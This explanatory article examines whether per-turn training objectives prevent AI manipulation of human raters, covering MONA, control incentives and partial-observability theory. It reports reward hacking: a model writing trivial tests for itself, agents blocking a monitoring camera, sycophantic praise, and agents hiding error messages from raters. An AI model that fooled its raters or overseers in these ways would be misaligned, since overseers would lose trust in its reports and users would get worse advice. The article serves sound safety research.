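# Influence on human judgment that pays off within a single turn

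## What is a per-turn objective, and why was it expected to prevent manipulation?

Developers of AI chat systems commonly train them on human judgments. People rate or compare the system's responses, and training makes the kinds of response they rate highly more frequent. Under a per-turn objective, each response earns credit only for its own rating. A response may also change the person who reads it, and so change the ratings that person gives next week, but it earns no credit for those later ratings. Some researchers have therefore seen per-turn objectives as a protection against manipulation, since changing someone's tastes or beliefs usually takes time to raise their ratings. The protection is partial, because a response can also sway the person who is about to rate it, and a per-turn objective fully rewards that influence.

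Suppose a user asks a chat system for an opinion on a plan to open a café on a street where two cafés have just closed. The user rates the answer from 1 to 10 right after reading it, long before the café makes or loses any money. The table compares three possible answers, with invented ratings.

| Answer | Rating now | Effect on the user's next ten ratings | Score if only this rating counts | Score if later ratings count too |
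|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism of the location | 6 | none | 6 | 6 |
| Warm praise for the plan | 8 | none | 8 | 8 |
| A case against listening to banks, accountants and friends | 5 | one point higher each | 5 | 10.9 |

If later ratings count, the answer that cuts the user off from other advice scores highest. If only the current rating counts, that answer scores lowest, as supporters of short horizons hoped, but praise then scores highest. Honest criticism doesn't score highest in either case.

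### The two objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior, with a score called the *reward*, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Here the reward comes from the judgment of a *rater*, who may be the user or an annotator working for the developer. The *policy* is the system's rule for picking an action in a given situation. For a chat system, the policy is the language model, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next response. A *turn*, which technical papers often call a step, is one response. It ends when the system receives a reward or a reply that it could react to.

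The *optimization horizon* is the number of turns whose rewards count when a response is evaluated in training. Most long-horizon methods also use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which reduces a reward slightly for each turn of delay. With γ at 0.9, as in the last column of the table, an extra point on the next turn is worth 0.9, and an extra point ten turns away is worth about 0.35. One extra point on each of the next ten turns adds about 5.9, which raises the total reward for the case against other advisers from 5 to 10.9.

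Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a proposal for training with short horizons, set the two objectives side by side. Write r(t) for the reward at turn t. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of

r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

up to the last turn of the interaction. The per-turn objective keeps only the first term, so training maximizes the expected value of

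r(t).

Setting γ to zero has the same effect as setting the horizon to one turn. Researchers call such an objective *myopic*.

### Why ordinary RLHF counts as per-turn

The best-known way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a set of comparisons. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) describes each one as a prompt, two responses from the language model and a record of which response the rater preferred. The developer uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer and gives any response a numerical score. The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher.

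No person needs to be present during that last step. If raters tended to choose praise over criticism when they compared answers about business plans, the reward model will have learned to score praise higher, and the language model can receive that higher score many thousands of times without anyone reading its answers. Some developers also repeat the whole procedure, with human raters judging new responses.

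In its usual form, this process treats each response as a single action with a single reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the usual formulation has no state transitions, meaning that the response does not lead to a new situation in which the model must act again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same arrangement as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, where each pull of the lever ends with its own payout.

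Many implementations of RLHF set the discount factor to one, but they are still myopic across turns, where the effective discount is zero. The factor of one applies to tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds a response, and makes every token share equally in the reward for the whole response. A long response leaves room for preparation within a single turn. A compliment in the first paragraph can make the reader less critical of a weak argument in the fifth, and one rating covers both.

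An earlier conversation in the prompt does not lengthen the horizon either. Suppose the café owner has been chatting for four turns and said in the second that they had already resigned from a job. Training on the fifth response takes those four turns as given and scores the response without simulating a sixth turn. The history does give the policy more information to use, and it could now reassure the user about the resignation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) notes that two candidate responses being compared share the same conversation up to that moment, so the rater judges only a local choice and not where each would lead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a formal study of changing preferences, accordingly lists RLHF for language models among the setups that resemble a myopic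 objective.

However, much current training is not per-turn. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a move from optimizing single responses toward optimizing whole conversations. In one formulation in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward for a customer conversation stays at zero until there is an outcome, such as a resolved complaint or a purchase. A remark in the second turn can then earn credit for a sale in the seventh. Training for agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, often works in a similar way. *SAPO* (2026) describes settings where the reward arrives only once the task is finished.

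Developers have a practical reason to train on longer horizons. In the 2024 study of multi-turn preferences, methods that used feedback on whole conversations clearly outperformed single-turn methods in a simulated tutoring dialogue, although the preferences came from a language model, Gemini Ultra, rather than from people. A developer can also apply both kinds of training to the same model, and then any safety argument based on short horizons covers only part of that model's training.

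### Why a short horizon looked like a safeguard

The argument for myopia is that changing what somebody likes or believes usually takes effort that could have gone into pleasing them now, while the benefit comes later, when the changed person gives better ratings. A system that gains nothing from a person's future state would therefore have no incentive to make that effort. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, who do not endorse the idea, summarize its appeal as "let's simply make the system unaware of the entire future."

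A per-turn objective is attractive partly because the designer does not need a list of manipulative tactics. Penalizing bad behavior works only when somebody can recognize it, but a per-turn objective removes the reward for every tactic that pays off in a later turn, including those nobody has thought of.

An early relative of the idea is the *approval-directed agent*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. The agent takes the action it expects a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length, rather than pursuing a goal in the world. Any long-term planning enters through the overseer, who can approve of an action because it seems likely to turn out well. Christiano argued for the design mostly on the basis of other advantages, such as that a badly specified overseer should produce a sluggish agent rather than a hostile one. But readers noticed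 that it resembled an agent with a one-step horizon, and one asked what would happen if the agent found a flaw in human psychology that let it obtain the top rating directly. Christiano accepted that a one-step horizon still allows some undesired behavior, but found it much less frightening than a long horizon.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, made the case for myopia more directly. They studied learning systems that change the people or data they later encounter, such as a news recommender that makes its readers' interests more predictable. They noted that the same problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, because altering people's preferences can make those preferences easier to satisfy. They argued that a myopic learner has no incentive to alter preferences, because doing so can improve only its future performance.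 They described the incentive as still *present* in the environment but *hidden* from the learner, which behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

They also tested whether it stays hidden. In their simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, so an agent that always cooperates averages zero per round and one that always defects averages minus one half. Cooperation here stands for any investment in the future, including unwelcome ones. With the discount factor at zero, the agent should always defect, and agents using a basic learning algorithm almost always did.

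The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer process that trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated, although each agent's learning rule still had a discount of zero. Agents that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier choices, so the outer process copied them. Even without an outer process, a standard method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, again with zero discount. Its current and previous actions tended to match, so it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had earned.

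These toy environments do not show that chat systems behave this way, but they do show that a zero in the training code is weak evidence of a truly per-turn objective. A developer who trains several versions of a model on immediate ratings and keeps whichever had the happiest users after a month has added a selection step with a one-month horizon. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raised the possibility that repeated retraining and tuning of recommender systems could likewise favor long-term manipulation, even when each round of training optimizes a short-term measure.

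Their paper is also the usual reference for the link between horizon and manipulation. They observed that a recommender cannot make a user addicted in a single step, but a sufficiently capable one that optimizes over many steps could shift the user gradually. Carroll, Foote and colleagues later cited this paper and work by Krueger and colleagues as arguing for keeping systems myopic. That is somewhat stronger than the 2023 paper's claim that long horizons provide more opportunities for manipulation. The paper also warns that platforms moving to long-term measures, partly to get rid of clickbait, could enable subtler manipulation that is harder to detect.

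Clickbait needs only one turn to work, because a sensational headline gets its click immediately. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that clickbait may have spread partly because of such one-step incentives. They drew a parallel with language models trained with RLHF, which often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because confident wording persuades annotators to approve answers they should have rejected. This was a conjecture, but if it is right, a per-turn objective would not prevent the problem, because the confident wording and the approval occur in the same turn.

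The word "manipulation" covers two kinds of influence, and a per-turn objective rewards only the second. *Delayed-payoff influence* is an effect on a person that raises rewards only in later turns, like persuading the café owner to stop consulting an accountant. *Within-turn influence* raises the rating of the same response that exerts it, as praise for the plan does. The same praise that gets an 8 today may also give the user lasting confidence that makes them more willing to sign a lease. Training on the immediate rating neither rewards nor penalizes that lasting confidence.

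## Which incentive does a one-turn horizon remove?

The most detailed case for a short horizon comes from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They had in mind future systems whose strategies people might not understand well enough to judge, so it mattered to them that a short horizon does not depend on anyone recognizing a bad strategy.

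### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms. In *single-step reward hacking*, the policy earns a high reward for one undesired action. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the policy earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary together but insufficient individually.

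Praise for the café plan is a single-step hack because one response is enough to earn the 8, while the case against banks, accountants and friends is a multi-step hack because its advantage comes only from the later responses.

Multi-step hacks are probably much harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can undermine the evaluation of a later one. Training can also lead a system into situations that no person has seen. The MONA paper illustrates this with a 2016 game in which the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and only later recognized as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is somebody's judgment, a baffling strategy that scores well might be brilliant or fooling the judge, and the judge may have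 no way to tell which.

The case for MONA therefore assumes that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, as Farquhar and colleagues write in a post about the paper. They reason that a developer can keep each step small enough to limit the damage, and that a single-step hack is more likely to produce useless behavior than harmful behavior. This reasoning is easier to accept for an agent clicking through web pages than for a chat system that repeats the same small flattery to millions of people.

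### Foresight from an overseer

Shortening the horizon has an obvious cost. Many useful actions pay off later, and an agent that earns nothing for later results has no reason to learn them. MONA makes up for this by adding a second term to the reward for each step. Training still looks only one step ahead, but it now maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where *approval* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another AI system, and may take weeks over a judgment if training can wait. But the overseer must not use the action's actual results, because multi-step hacking came back in a test where approval depended on outcomes.

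Suppose an experienced restaurateur reads the three answers about the café and adds 3 points to the honest criticism, expecting it to save the user money, but adds none to the other two. The criticism now scores 9, the praise 8, and the case against other advisers 5. This result doesn't require counting a later rating, but it does depend on the restaurateur forecasting well and not being swayed by the praise.

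The post calls this *foresight-via-reward* and contrasts it with *foresight-via-optimization*, which ordinary reinforcement learning produces. There, credit for a late reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible, so the system can learn a plan that no one predicted or understood. With MONA, an action that prepares for the future earns credit only if the overseer can see why it might help. The change to the training procedure is small. In the language model experiments, the researchers recorded the agent's attempts as usual, split each recording into one-step episodes, and ran the standard training update on those.

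How capable the resulting agent can be depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn, the one-step agent will act optimally over the whole task. If approval reflects what a human expert would earn, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. Real overseers will fall short of both, and an agent trained this way would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's famous move, whose value surprised experts. Partly because of this loss of capability, the researchers recommended closer monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of early 2025.

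### What a control incentive is

The paper states its main claim in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could achieve a higher score by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. A control incentive exists when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the agent's score.

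In the café example, one path runs from the response to the user's decision to stop seeing an accountant, and then to a higher rating next week. This path gives the system an incentive to control whether the user sees an accountant if next week's rating counts in training. Otherwise, the path leads to nothing the system is trained to increase, so the incentive disappears.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current one to the end of the episode. In the proof, each state affects the next, so an action can affect every later reward, and the ordinary agent's score includes all of those rewards. The MONA agent's score excludes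 later rewards, and they don't influence anything the score includes.

### A model that writes its own tests

To test whether removing the incentive changes what a system learns, the researchers built an environment where a language model helps set the standard for its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a short programming problem. In the first step, it writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. In the second step, it writes a program and is rewarded mainly for the share of its own tests that the program passes.

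A second copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests for validity and correctness, but nobody checks whether they cover the problem. The model can therefore hack the task in two steps, by writing tests that are correct but trivial and then writing a program that does almost nothing except pass them. The model gets no extra reward for trivial tests in the first step, and such a program would fail a proper set of tests, so the hack works only if the model takes both steps.

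The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods received identical rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program could also give credit to the tests written before it. Unusually, the prompts told the model to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. The researchers believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

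After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, though the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. After about 500, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Overall, the ordinary agent scored higher on the tests it had written, and the MONA agent scored higher on separate tests that neither had seen. The MONA agent also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to rely on them.

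The first reward did not favor variety, so the MONA agent could have earned just as much with ten copies of one valid test. Its better tests presumably came from habits the model already had, which MONA left unchanged and ordinary training gradually removed. A model that started with a bad habit might also keep it under MONA if the reward neither favored nor penalized it.

### A camera that can be blocked

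A two-step task can't show what happens as the horizon grows, so the researchers also used a simple simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, loses 0.01 for each move, and has at most 50 moves. The designers want it to push in one box and stop. A camera enforces this by ending the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

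The researchers created the approval signal by computing a policy that solves the task as intended, then scoring each action by how well that policy could continue from there. With a horizon of one move and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

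The length of the hack mattered too. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon before hacking appeared. This is hard to use in practice because developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack in a real task takes.

A further test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training taught it the intended behavior in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. This is good evidence that MONA works by changing what training rewards, rather than by keeping the agent from finding the hack. It also shows that MONA can remove bad behavior an agent has already learned, at least when the overseer's approval clearly favors something better.

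Few real tasks have an overseer that good. Heath (2026) tested a weaker one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath replaced the exact approval signal with two small classifiers trained on examples, one to recognize intended behavior and the other to recognize hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The table compares the best of these runs with results the original team released for neural network agents.

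| Training method | Hacked the camera | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The zero in the last row is not very reassuring. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and this one had far less training than the others. Most configurations also had only one run. Whether longer training would produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back is still unknown.

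### Can a system trained one step at a time still plan?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted system. To train a capable agent on approval alone, the overseer has to score each action by its likely consequences. The agent then does best by predicting those scores, and one good way to do that is to work out the consequences itself. So the agent may learn to plan far ahead even though each reward covers a single step.

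Ngo supported this with a short derivation. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Now define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose an agent with a long horizon trains on R. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. The subtracted term cancels that second part and leaves exactly M(s, a). The long-horizon agent trained on R and the one-step agent trained on M therefore have the same best policy.

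Ngo's construction is consistent with the MONA experiments, which kept the rewards fixed and changed only the horizon. The construction also changes the reward, by just enough to keep the best policy the same. It shows that a one-step horizon is no safer than the approval being optimized.

Ngo also described how delayed manipulation might return. A system might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill the later chapters with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it will contain the propaganda, which may persuade the overseer to approve the opening. A less detailed prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that it would be good enough to train a competitive system. The worry applies mainly to overseers who make detailed forecasts, which a user rating a chat response on the spot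 is unlikely to do.

In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that such training doesn't make a system think myopically. He defended it on the grounds that mistakes in approval tend to do less harm than mistakes in an ordinary reward. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has reason to seize whatever helps it collect more, but an overseer who saw it start to do so could disapprove of that step. Much of the disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without predicting its results. Ngo thought they mostly can't, at least when agents use novel strategies, and in that case the overseer might as well look at the results.

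By 2025, Farquhar and colleagues on the MONA team had acknowledged the objection that an agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future self to pursuing them. They reply that the training gives the agent no incentive to do this, though it might still happen to select an agent that does. An agent could also stumble into a multi-step hack if each step looked best to the overseer. They expect such accidents to be rarer and less dangerous than hacks that training searches for, which seems reasonable, though they could not prove it. A longer horizon does not always bring a higher total reward. In one small example from the paper, an agent looking one step ahead collects 91 points, while an agent looking two steps ahead ends up with −91.

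### The incentive that remains

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as their example. A chat system that picks the response matching a user's beliefs over the truthful one gets its reward in that same step. The coding experiment also had a single-step hack. In its second step, the model could write a program that looked up each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem, and it sometimes did so under MONA. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, so the fix came from the reward rather than the horizon.

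More recently, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reported reward hacking in both single-turn and multi-turn training. The researchers first trained a model to write one response at a time, with a reward model scoring each. The scores kept rising, while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. Training over whole simulated conversations produced much the same curves and some of the same habits, such as packing several questions into one response. This suggests that a system can exploit at least some of the same weaknesses in one turn as it learns to exploit over many.

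In the theorem's diagram, the current state comes after the agent's action and before the reward. In a conversation, that state would naturally include the rater, who has just read the response and may be reassured or doubtful when judging it. A one-turn horizon does not remove the incentive to control that state. Asking for approval as well as an immediate rating does not remove it either, because the agent can gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If a response about the café promises that trade on the street always recovers by spring, and the restaurateur believes it, both the rating and the approval go up.

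## Why can influencing the rater still be the best move within one turn?

MONA leaves in place an incentive to control the rater's state before the rating. A response that a person would object to could earn a higher rating than one they would welcome because a rater of chat responses reads a response before rating it, so any change it makes in them has already happened when they give the rating. In the argument for short horizons, by contrast, influence is a sacrifice now for a benefit later.

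### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next situation, and one fixed reward function. A fixed reward function can't represent a response changing the person who scores it.

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 study of changing preferences, replace the single reward function with a family of them. In their *Dynamic Reward MDP*, the person is always in some cognitive state, written θ (theta), and each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change both the outside world and the person, so the rule for what happens next gives the probability of a pair,

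T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s and θ are the current situation and cognitive state, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are what follows. The cognitive state includes whatever affects how the person evaluates a response: preferences, but also beliefs and mood. The same answer to the same question can get a 4 from a user in one state and a 9 from the same user in another.

People also change on their own, so the study compares how a person's cognitive state develops under a policy with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. The policy influences the person if the two differ. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person.

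In the study's main example, on each turn a system either shows a man called Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing leaves him in his ordinary state or returns him to it. In his ordinary state, Bob scores the theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. The table gives the total scores for two simple policies.

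| Which Bob gives the scores | Turns counted | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was before each response | 1 | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as he was before each response | 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| Bob as he was before each response | 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is after the response | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The first three rows show the argument for short horizons. The system loses 100 on the first turn by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it needs at least three turns to come out ahead. In the last row, influence wins 100 to 10 within a single turn. The loss disappears because ordinary Bob, who would have objected, never gives a score. A short horizon therefore protects Bob only if he scores the response with the judgment he had before it influenced him.

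The effect on the rater only has to last until the rating, so influence can work even though reading one response won't turn anyone into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing is worth 10, so influencing Bob is the better move within one turn if it raises his score for the theories from −100 to anything above 10. A chat response usually needs a much smaller shift to score higher than the closest alternative.

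The arithmetic also assumes that a 100 from one Bob and a 10 from the other are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that scholars dispute whether such comparisons make sense, even between two states of one person. Training still makes the comparison because it uses only the numbers.

### Which state gives the rating in RLHF?

Carroll and colleagues list ordinary RLHF twice in their catalogue of training methods. In one listing, they classify it as myopic and leave open whether the score comes from the rater's state before or after reading. In the other, they count each token as a step, so RLHF resembles what they call *final reward*, where the state a person ends up in evaluates everything that led there. They concede that this second description stretches the idea of preference change, because it treats every word as a chance to sway the reader. The two descriptions are compatible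 because RLHF scores a single response, and the rater gives that score after reading it.

A reward model can't be flattered or reassured while it computes a score, but it was trained on the judgments of people who read the responses first and could be swayed by them. The system therefore has an incentive to write what would have swayed those annotators, who may differ from the users who later read its answers.

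Asking raters to compare responses probably weakens some kinds of influence. A rater who chooses between two responses has usually read both, so a joke in one that improves the rater's mood may help the other as well. A claim that makes the other response look mistaken doesn't help it in this way. Giving a thumbs-up to a single response lacks even this limited protection, because there is no other response for the good mood to help.

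### How the horizon affects influence

A longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible. The recommender, for example, needs many steps to make a user addicted. If the horizon is too short, a system cannot complete the process in training, so it cannot learn that doing so increases its reward. The same limit applies to influence that users welcome, such as teaching a difficult idea over several exchanges.

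A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, as it does when Bob's score counts for three turns instead of two. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states, actions have deterministic effects, and the change in state is permanent. If the system can get a higher average reward per turn after the change than it ever could without it, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward the system gives up to cause the change, because that fixed loss becomes small when averaged over enough turns.

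The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can count the later harm that influence does. The study's example is clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader rates a sensational headline 8 and solid news 5. After one piece of clickbait, the reader loses trust in the service and rates it 1 on every later turn. Over one turn, clickbait earns 8 and solid news 5. Over two turns, the totals are 9 and 10, and over ten turns they are 17 and 50. YouTube was among the platforms that tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

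Even then, the problem can remain on the last turn. The highest score over ten turns is 53, which the system gets by choosing news for nine turns and clickbait on the tenth, when the reader's disappointment can no longer lower later scores. The best policy in the study's own version of the example also switches to clickbait on the final turn. If the horizon instead moves forward with every turn, so that the system always looks at least two turns ahead, it keeps choosing news because the final turn never arrives. In a training conversation with a fixed end, the horizon for the final response is therefore effectively a single turn.

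All three effects can appear in one case. In another of the study's constructed examples, influence takes two turns to work, and the system loses 10 on each. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while leaving the person alone earns 1 every turn. With a horizon of one turn, the system cannot change the person. With two to five turns, it can, but it would earn less than by leaving the person alone. Influence earns more with six to fifteen turns, and less again with sixteen or more.

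A shorter horizon is not always safer. The study also includes a case where influence is best at every odd horizon and never at an even one. Influence earns 1 each turn, while holding back earns almost nothing on the first turn and then alternates between 2 and 0. This pattern is unlikely in practice. Clickbait is a more serious counterexample because it occurs in real services and is most rewarding at the shortest horizon.

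### Three routes to a higher rating

Bob's case depends on a change in the person, but clickbait gets its 8 points from a weakness for sensational headlines that the reader already had. The loss of trust is a side effect that gains the system nothing. A response can raise its own rating by changing the rater, by exploiting a weakness the rater already has, or by hiding something from them.

A response that exploits an existing bias doesn't change the rater's standards. The café owner who gives praise an 8 already liked praise before the conversation started. Carroll and colleagues add that a model can pick up clues about a user's state from the conversation and tailor its answer to them without planning beyond the current response. It may win over one café owner with praise and another with a show of technical detail.

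A response can also change the rater's beliefs or mood while they read. The false promise that trade always recovers by spring changes what the rater believes. A change in mood can affect the rating even if the response makes no claim about the plan. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, emotional framing can sway a judgment through feelings rather than the merits of the argument.

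Influence can score higher within a single turn even when the person prefers doing nothing both before and after being influenced. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in their ordinary state rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, they rate doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. Every rating is 20 points higher in the influenced state, much as it might be for someone in a good mood. If the person rates the response in the state it leaves them in, influence earns 20 and doing nothing earns 5.

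The remaining way to influence the rater is to hide what they would mark down. Suppose the system looked up the café's street, found a notice that roadworks will close it for a year, and left this out of an encouraging answer. The user rates the answer higher than they would have if they had seen the notice, even though their tastes haven't changed and every sentence in the answer may be true.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

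*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal theory of this third route. It studies a rater who has fixed standards and judges well but sees only part of what the system did. The rater forms a belief about the unseen part, works out the expected value of what probably happened, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value. Lang and colleagues regard this as an optimistic picture of human judgment and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

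J(π) is the average true value of what a policy π does, and J_obs(π) is its average value as it appears to the rater. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if comparisons are unlimited and each situation always looks the same to the rater, the optimal policies under RLHF are those that maximize J_obs, so training selects for behavior that looks good to the rater.

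A short calculation shows what this does to behavior. Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π), the average error in a policy's favor. Let π* be a policy that is truly best and π_obs one that looks best. Since π_obs looks at least as good as π*,

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of the rater's error. If the policy that looks best is actually 4 points worse than the best policy, the rater's error must favor it by at least 4 points more than it favors the best policy.

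The error can shift in a policy's favor in only two ways: the rater overestimates the system's work more, or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* if the policy also looks better overall. They call the second *overjustification* if the policy is truly worse, because the system then gives up too much real performance to make a good impression. In their main theorem, they prove that if a policy looks best but isn't, it must show at least one of the two when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

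They illustrate this with a software agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The rater reads only the log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose the rater counts hiding an error as 5 points worse than the failure itself. The table shows how each outcome looks to a rater who thinks a log that mentions only the drivers has a 20 or 60 percent chance of hiding a failure.

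| What happened | True value | As seen with 20% suspicion | As seen with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 | −5 |

When the rater's suspicion is 20 percent, a hidden failure looks 3 points better than an open one, although it is actually 5 points worse. Training will therefore favor an agent that hides errors. If r is the extra penalty for hiding (5 points here), the incentive disappears once suspicion rises above 5/(5 + r), or 50 percent. If raters don't mind the hiding itself, r is zero, and only complete certainty that a failure was hidden removes the incentive.

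Greater suspicion causes its own problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1. A rater with 60 percent suspicion rates that honest choice at −5. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater rates it accurately, so training favors the attempt even though stopping is better. In this behavior, called overjustification, the agent no longer deceives anyone, but it wastes effort to prove that it isn't hiding a failure.

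The agent has the same incentive to hide the error whether its horizon is one turn or many. It performs several actions, but one rating covers the whole log, and hiding the error raises that rating. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with simulated hindsight, also separates this problem from users' mistakes about later consequences, because this problem arises entirely within the immediate interaction.

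*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts a case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their positive feedback reinforced behavior that looked like a grasp, and this required no plan to deceive them.

A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would remove the incentive, because they would judge each policy correctly without seeing any log. More practically, the developer could model what raters believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that this can fail even when the model of the rater is perfect. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression, so the developer can infer only an average value for the two from the rater's choices. A reward function that assigns a much higher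 value to suppression can therefore fit the data perfectly. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the truly best policy, while the corrected method found it three times, once by what the researchers consider luck.

These results do not cover what the system tells the rater. In the model, what the rater sees depends on what happened, not on how the system describes it. Lang and colleagues mention, but do not analyze, an AI asset manager that reports gains while the client is losing money. A chat response consists entirely of the system's own descriptions, so a chat system can combine hiding with false reassurance.

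### Is this influence, or only a faulty reward?

A skeptic could object that the first route involves no influence. On this view, the café owner already liked praise, the answer changed nothing about them, and the problem is that a rating for praise is a poor measure of good advice. The example would then be about a badly chosen reward rather than changing preferences.

Carroll and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that a change in beliefs, or a loss of appetite after breakfast, should generally not count as a change in what a person wants. But methods that learn from ratings cannot reliably distinguish such changes from changes in preferences. The study therefore informally defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce from that person in their present state. By this definition, a passing mood changes the reward function as long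 as the method mistakes moods for preferences.

They also doubt that anyone could recover a "true" reward function behind the ratings. The developer would need either raters who are fully informed, calm and impartial, or a method that removes every bias from people's feedback, which earlier work has shown to be impossible in general.

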